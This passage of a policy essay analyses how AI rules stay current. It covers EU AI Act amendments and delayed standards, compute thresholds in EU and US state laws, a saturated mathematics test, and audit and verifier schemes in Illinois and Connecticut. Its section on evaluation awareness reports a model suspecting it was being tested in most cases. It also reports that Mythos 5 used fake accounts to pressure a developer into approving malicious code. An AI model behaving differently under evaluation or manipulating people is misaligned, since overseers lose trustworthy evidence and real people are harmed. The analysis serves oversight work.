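| Mechanism | What it can update | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes defined in advance | The provider's own system | Of little use to exempt systems |
| Common specifications | Requirements for which standards are missing or inadequate | The Commission has to write them |
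| Certificate expiry | Systems that a notified body has certified | Loan-scoring systems have no certificate |
| Powers to amend the annexes | The high-risk list, required documents and assessment procedures | Cannot rewrite the core duties |
| Scheduled reviews | The high-risk list every year, the whole Act every four years from 2029 | A review need not lead to any change |

If the standards organisations are late or produce inadequate standards, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. In principle this prevents CEN and CENELEC from holding up the law, but the Commission did not have the specifications ready in time. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists this delay among its reasons for postponing the duties.

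Certificate expiry works much like Florida's approval of hurricane models. A notified body must reassess the system before extending its certificate, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The Commission can move loan scoring into the group that needs outside assessment, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. The second condition is sensible, given what happened to the queue for encryption modules.

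The Commission can use its amending powers without a new law. An amendment takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. This is much quicker than OSHA's procedure for a single chemical. The powers also cover the Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models, and they renew automatically every five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. But the Commission decides whether to use them, and its duty to review the high-risk list each year does not require it to make changes.

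### How quickly older product standards changed

Harmonised standards have supported EU product law since the 1980s, and some editions have lasted a long time. The main safety standard for industrial robots went from 2011 to 2025 without a new edition. The standard for safety-related control systems in machines had editions in 2015 and 2023. The Commission cited the 2023 edition a year later but allowed manufacturers to rely on the 2015 edition until May 2027, by which time it will have been usable for more than a decade.

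The standard on chemicals in toys changed faster, with new editions in 2013 and 2019 and several amendments, partly because the EU kept lowering the legal limits. CEN and CENELEC review every standard at least every five years, but they can decide to leave it unchanged.

These examples are too few to give an average, but a gap of eight or fourteen years would be far too long for some AI standards. A standard for testing AI written in 2015 would have predated the type of network behind today's chatbots. Quality management standards should stay useful for longer, because a procedure for recording complaints works for almost any kind of model. Standards on cybersecurity and bias depend on current attacks and test methods, so they will probably need revising much sooner.

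### The 2026 amendment

The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed it. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin (both dates from the Council of the EU). Even if CEN and CENELEC had met the second deadline, companies would have had no time to apply the standards.

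On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available. They would have applied six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems, and no later than December 2, 2027. For AI in products, they would have applied twelve months after it, and no later than August 2, 2028. Companies whose experts were slow to finish a standard would therefore have had more time to comply. The Parliament and the Council instead fixed the two deadlines as the starting dates, a delay of sixteen months for Annex III systems such as loan scoring and twelve months for AI in products.

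Opinion on the delay was divided. The trade association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, while telecoms groups wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million (all from Niestadt). Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo was critical, writing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time".

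The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline and just over eight months after the proposal. The EU can evidently change even the Act's core timetable quickly, but this change gave industry more time. Like the NAIC's quick replacement of credit ratings, it is only weak evidence that regulators would tighten rules as quickly.

Late standards had delayed an EU law before. Cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment were due to apply in August 2024, but the Commission postponed them for a year because the standards were not ready. When it cited the standards in January 2025, it added restrictions. For example, a device that let its owner use it without a password got no presumption of conformity on that point. A restriction lets the Commission endorse the sound parts of a standard without waiting for a new edition.

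### Where the AI standards stand

| Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Harmonised, with effect from October 14, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Consultation until July 30, 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Risk management | Consultation until July 30, 2026 |
| Logging | Consultation until August 20, 2026 |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review in July 2026 |
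| Bias | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

The date for quality management comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the forecast for cybersecurity from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and the rest from Danish Standards.

The loan-scoring company needs the standards on bias and data quality most, and they are the furthest behind. The quality management standard took just under a year from the start of its consultation to its legal effect. If consultation on the bias and data quality standards started in September 2026 and they take as long, they will be ready around September 2027, about three months before the duties begin. A further delay of about three months would leave the company without a presumption of conformity on either subject. The Commission's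 draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late, coming out on May 19, 2026, after a February deadline (Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

### Two readings of the delay

The delay may have kept the EU from endorsing immature standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the final vote if its consultation was favourable, and that they would deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called this an exceptional and temporary measure and promised to start on the next version immediately after publication. But the first version could have gained legal force with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out, and companies would have built their procedures around it. The quality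 management standard still went through a final vote, and the later dates give CEN and CENELEC less reason to skip the vote for the others.

The other reading is that providers are setting the standards themselves until the official ones appear. The loan-scoring company has to decide now how to measure bias and how much error to accept, because banks ask about both before they buy. Banks may copy its answers into their contracts, and its experts may bring the same methods to the drafting committee. If the official standard then required a different method, many companies would have to redo their work. Freddie Mac's score of 660 became entrenched in a similar way, starting as a soft minimum and becoming the cutoff for prime lending. For AI this is still a prediction, and early practice could also help by showing the committee which tests work.

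The first reading is a good argument for starting the duties later, but not for the longer exemption that came with the delay. The original Act exempted only systems on the market before August 2, 2026. The amendment moved that date along with the others, so a loan-scoring system launched in November 2027 can now avoid the high-risk duties for as long as its design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to hurry new systems onto the market before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. Lawmakers could have given everyone until December 2027 to comply and still kept the old cut-off for the exemption. They could also have set an end date for private systems' exemption, as they did for systems that public authorities use.

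## Compute thresholds, capability tests and outside verifiers for frontier AI

Nobody has a complete test for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A loan-scoring system does one job, so its maker can list most of the ways it could fail, but a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which developers need extra rules. Regulators and developers rely on evaluations to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. Illinois and Connecticut have also passed laws that provide for outside verifiers.

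### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but below the threshold that three US states use.

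| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for large developers | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
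| New York | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | The legislature |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 |

The Illinois law largely follows the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

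In the EU, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it is above the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it is unusually capable or has many business users. The Illinois definition instead classifies a general-purpose model as a frontier model based solely on whether it exceeds 10^26 operations.

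The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. If the developer in the example uses another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.12 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold even though its number of parameters hasn't changed.

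In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend a new threshold in its annual report, but only the legislature can adopt it. The first report is due in January 2029, two years after the law takes effect. These reports at least give the law a regular review, which OSHA's exposure limits never had.

The similarity of the state laws could make the compute threshold harder to change. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions nearly identical and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect already created one, because developers will offer the same models nationwide. Common rules save developers money, so they would have good reason to oppose a state changing its threshold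 alone.

### Which models the thresholds catch in 2026

The thresholds probably still cover the best models from the largest companies, which have used more and more compute for training. Outsiders cannot check this precisely because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. This is mainly a problem for the EU, whose threshold is a tenth of the states'. The states limit the problem by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, but this also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model.

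Missing a capable model is the more serious error. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its 2024 model V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 rivalled leading American ones in early 2025.

More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. On cybersecurity tasks, they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous ability in a leading closed model could therefore be available for download within months, far sooner than a state legislature is likely to revise a definition. The comparison does not include how much computing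 either model took to train, so both may be above the EU threshold.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose the developer in the example uses its large model to help train a 60-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold in the table, but the model may keep much of the large one's skill. The Illinois definition does not mention distillation, so the large model's computing probably doesn't count towards the small one's total.

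It isn't even clear whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold. Suppose the computing needed to produce a given ability halves each year. An ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028, so lawmakers would have to lower a threshold meant to cover models with that ability. But if the best models keep using more computing, lawmakers would have to raise a threshold meant to cover only the best.

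Compute is still a useful first filter because a developer can calculate it before training the model. But regulators need evaluations to determine whether a model below the threshold is safe, or which of two models above it is more dangerous.

### A five-year rule based on one mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised edition, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. This history shows how quickly a rule that names one test could go out of date, although FrontierMath is not a safety test.

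Suppose that in July 2025 a regulator decided to certify any model that scored at least 50 percent on Tier 4 as "highly capable in mathematics". It planned to revise the rule every five years, the longest that CEN and CENELEC leave a standard without review. At first no model would have qualified. Fourteen months later, the best model would have solved almost every problem. For the remaining 46 months, the certificate would not distinguish a model that barely passed from one far better than GPT-6 Astra. Publishing the scores would hardly help, because no later model could beat GPT-6 Astra by more than 2.4 points.

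The rule would work even worse if the regulator treated a score below 50 percent as a sign of safety and cleared every such model for release. That rule would have cleared every model in July 2025. By late 2026 it would have blocked the strongest ones, whether or not their developers had made them safe. The regulator would then have had to block each new leading model until 2030 or ignore its own rule.

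Because the rule named the 2025 edition, the regulator would also have had to keep using the old questions after Epoch revised them, including any errors the revision corrected. The two scores are not strictly comparable because of the revision, but new questions can hardly explain most of a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent.

A saturated test can still show that a model has a minimum ability, much as a driving test does. If a regulator only needs to know whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, a pass remains informative even after every leading model has passed. The test stops being useful when the regulator needs to know how far the models exceed that minimum.

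### Models that suspect they are being tested

Unlike a hurricane model, a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example when it has a chance to cheat. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

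Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 10 percent of all other cases. If it classifies 96 percent of an evaluation's cases as likely tests, the measured rate of harmful action will be 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 percent. If it classifies only 10 percent of cases in ordinary use that way, the real rate will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 percent, almost seven times as high. Running more evaluation cases would make the 1.36 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

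But if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, the two rates are the same and the evaluation is valid even at 96 percent. The size of the effect therefore matters more than how often a model suspects a test, and much less is known about it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence Anthropic has published on how models' awareness of being tested relates to their choices. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each test transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report*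 (2026), which predates Mythos 5.2, lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the cause of good behaviour matters. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

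Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

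Their advice is sound, but it does not apply equally to good behaviour. A model that attacks while suspecting a test has shown that it will attack in at least some circumstances, but good behaviour under the same suspicion may only be a response to the test. Certificates depend on passed evaluations, which are therefore weaker evidence than failed ones.

If a test never changes, its scenarios can end up in the text that developers use for training, and later models may then recognise them more easily. A regulator could keep the scenarios secret and replace them every year, but it would then be harder to tell whether a better score came from a safer model or easier scenarios.

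### Yearly audits in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year. Each developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, such as a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without real human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

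The developer chooses its own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore get a clean report by sticking to them. The public can at least see the thresholds in the published framework, unless the developer redacts them.

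The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The law forbids them from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. These rules remove the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be.

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors the right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that they read it on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

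The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify any, so the requirement can change as the profession's methods improve. Until auditors agree on methods for frontier AI, however, a developer can look for an auditor whose methods suit it. The law has no procedure for approving auditors or for removing one that does poor work, though the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

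Some outside evaluation already takes place voluntarily. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. The summary was also already dated when METR published it on November 9, because its observations were from September 23 and METR had since released a broader assessment based on much more internal information.

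### Connecticut's pilot

From October 2027, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five independent verification organisations. Developers can ask one of them to assess a model but are not required to.

| Question | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Mostly the developer, in its framework | The verifier proposes them and the state decides whether to approve the verifier |
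| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer, from at most five |
| Who pays? | The developer | The law does not say |
| Can the state remove a verifier? | No procedure | Yes |
| When does the scheme end? | No end date | March 31, 2031 |

An applicant has to name the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of each risk, and propose measurements and targets. Suppose one verifier allows a chatbot to give one dangerous medical answer per 1,000 questions and another allows five. A developer whose chatbot gives three will go to the second. The developer ends up with the weaker test even if both verifiers are honest and independent, much as a mortgage lender can submit whichever credit score brings the lower fee. The department could prevent this by refusing the second verifier's target or by requiring a common one.

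The reward for verification is small. A developer can use it as evidence only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a risk that the verifier assessed. It has no weight against the state. A poor method is therefore less likely to become entrenched, because companies lose little if the state drops it. The small reward may also mean that few developers take part.

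The commissioner who runs the department can suspend or remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading. The commissioner can also do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. The first ground lets the commissioner act before anyone gets hurt, though harm is likely to be the clearest evidence. The law does not say what happens to models that a removed verifier has already approved, so their developers might keep advertising a verification that nobody maintains.

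The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. In that time it has to approve verifiers, and they have to find clients and assess their models. There may be too few results to show whether verified models cause less harm. The 2031 end date is more useful, because the pilot will lapse unless legislators continue it.

### The dispute over setting standards early

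The argument for certifying AI soon is that buyers can't otherwise recognise good work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers then distrust every car, so the seller of a good one can't get a fair price. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on safety may earn no more than one that only claims to.

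They surveyed ten existing schemes, from the EU AI Act to company toolkits, and rated only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving buyers a usable signal. They want independent certifiers to produce comparable results based on how systems perform in real use, including evidence that the systems do some good. Their model for adoption is SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data. No law required it, but it became nearly compulsory once business customers began to demand it from suppliers.

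The example supports the claim that a voluntary certificate can gain market force, but it also shows how one could become locked in. Once thousands of purchasing contracts name a certificate, its owner cannot easily replace the method behind it. For much the same reason, bond ratings stayed in private contracts after federal agencies removed them from their rules.

A certifier that waited to collect a year of results from real use would often be judging a model that its developer had already replaced. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic had documented Mythos 5.2 by early November.

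In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI companies publish their own evaluations and policymakers treat these as if they were agreed standards. In most industries, experts and affected groups agree on a standard first, and evaluators then check products against it. New AI tests appear constantly and nobody has settled which ones matter, so a company can choose the tests that suit it.

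Letting a developer choose which test its model takes can have a large effect even if every test is fair. Suppose an average model has a one in ten chance of looking excellent on any single test by luck. If its developer can pick from ten unrelated tests, the chance that the model looks excellent on at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

Abdu and Jacobs also warn that powerful companies may favour complicated standards because new competitors find them harder to meet. This criticism applies less to the state frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI may support those laws simply because it wants one set of rules. A certificate that customers demand from every supplier would threaten small companies more, because customers are unlikely to exempt them.

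Their remedy is to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to give the public and experts in the relevant harms a real say in those standards. This would make it harder for companies to pick their own criteria, but agreement takes time, as the EU's late standards show. Until then, regulators have to use imperfect tests or none. Using a company's test is defensible if the regulator treats it as temporary and sets an end date for any rule that includes it.

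### Standards with version numbers

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think better design can avoid both outdated standards and barriers to small companies. They propose a label that software can read, with standard fields for a system's bias, energy use, training data and known limits. Their standards would state what a developer has to demonstrate and leave the method open. Each version of the standards would have a number, so a buyer could see which requirements a system had met.

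For the medical chatbot, such a standard could set a limit of one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions. If researchers found a better way to detect dangerous answers, developers could adopt it without waiting for a new limit. But someone must still decide which tests count as proof. Developers can again pick the easiest tests if the choice is theirs, while a list written into the standard will become outdated. Wasi and colleagues would require developers to disclose which measure they chose and why, which would help auditors spot a convenient choice but would not forbid it.

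The proposal also distinguishes between showing that nobody has altered a result and showing that the result is true. A digital signature can do only the first. For the second, the proposal calls for independent auditors to repeat the evaluation on the same data. This would catch invented numbers but repeat any flaw in the data. For example, a model that had already seen the questions in training would do well both times. Auditors therefore also need new questions, and the proposal's spot checks on systems in use could supply some.

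Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates can cause "compliance fatigue and certification churn", so they propose publishing major versions every few years and letting particular fields add faster extensions in between. The schedule for major versions suits the label's format, which has little reason to change often, but it is too slow for the tests. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5 to 97.6 percent in less time than one major version would last. Most updates to the tests would therefore have to come through the extensions.

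### Expiry dates and the cost of renewal

The laws and proposals differ most in whether anything lapses if nobody acts.

| Scheme or proposal | Planned revision | What lapses or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developers review their frameworks every year, and a state agency can recommend changes to the law | Registration lasts a year, and each audit covers one year's compliance |
| Connecticut | Verifiers reassess a model after a material change | The whole pilot, in March 2031 |
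| Papakonstantinou and colleagues | "Structured update cycles" of unspecified length | No expiry date for certificates |
| Abdu and Jacobs | Public deliberation continues after a standard is in use | They propose no certificate |
| Wasi and colleagues | Major versions every few years, with faster extensions | Certifiers revoke a certificate if later results differ from the certified ones |

Unlike Florida's expiring approvals, the yearly registration in Illinois mainly records who owns the company and whom to contact. A developer can renew it without showing that a model is still safe. The yearly audit is a better safeguard, although it examines the developer's compliance rather than the quality of its tests.

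In Connecticut, a change to a model's training data, use or setting can trigger a new assessment. But an unchanged model may keep its verification even if researchers later discover that a test misses a common kind of attack. Revocation has a similar gap, because somebody has to notice the problem and prove it. If verification has an expiry date, the developer has to show that the model passes current tests to renew it.

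But shorter terms are more expensive, especially for small companies. Suppose a full assessment costs $400,000. Renewing every year would cost a developer that earns $500 million a year 0.08 percent of its revenue, and one that earns $5 million 8 percent. Renewing every six months would double those shares to 0.16 and 16 percent. Short terms are meant to keep certificates current, but they could leave only large companies able to afford them.

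Verifiers also have limited time. If five organisations can each complete ten assessments a year, they can renew 40 one-year certificates with capacity to spare. If the certificates lasted six months, they would need to do 80 assessments a year, and the backlog would grow by 30 a year. Developers would then wait longer for each renewal, as makers of encryption modules have, and might put off improvements that require a new assessment.

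A verifier can reduce the cost by repeating only the parts of its assessment that are out of date. It could run new tests for cyberattacks every few months but review how the company handles complaints only every two years. Florida's inspectors save time similarly by concentrating on what has changed in a hurricane model. This is harder with a frontier model, because further training to improve one skill can alter behaviour elsewhere. The verifier would still need to test a sample of the skills that the developer did not mean to change.
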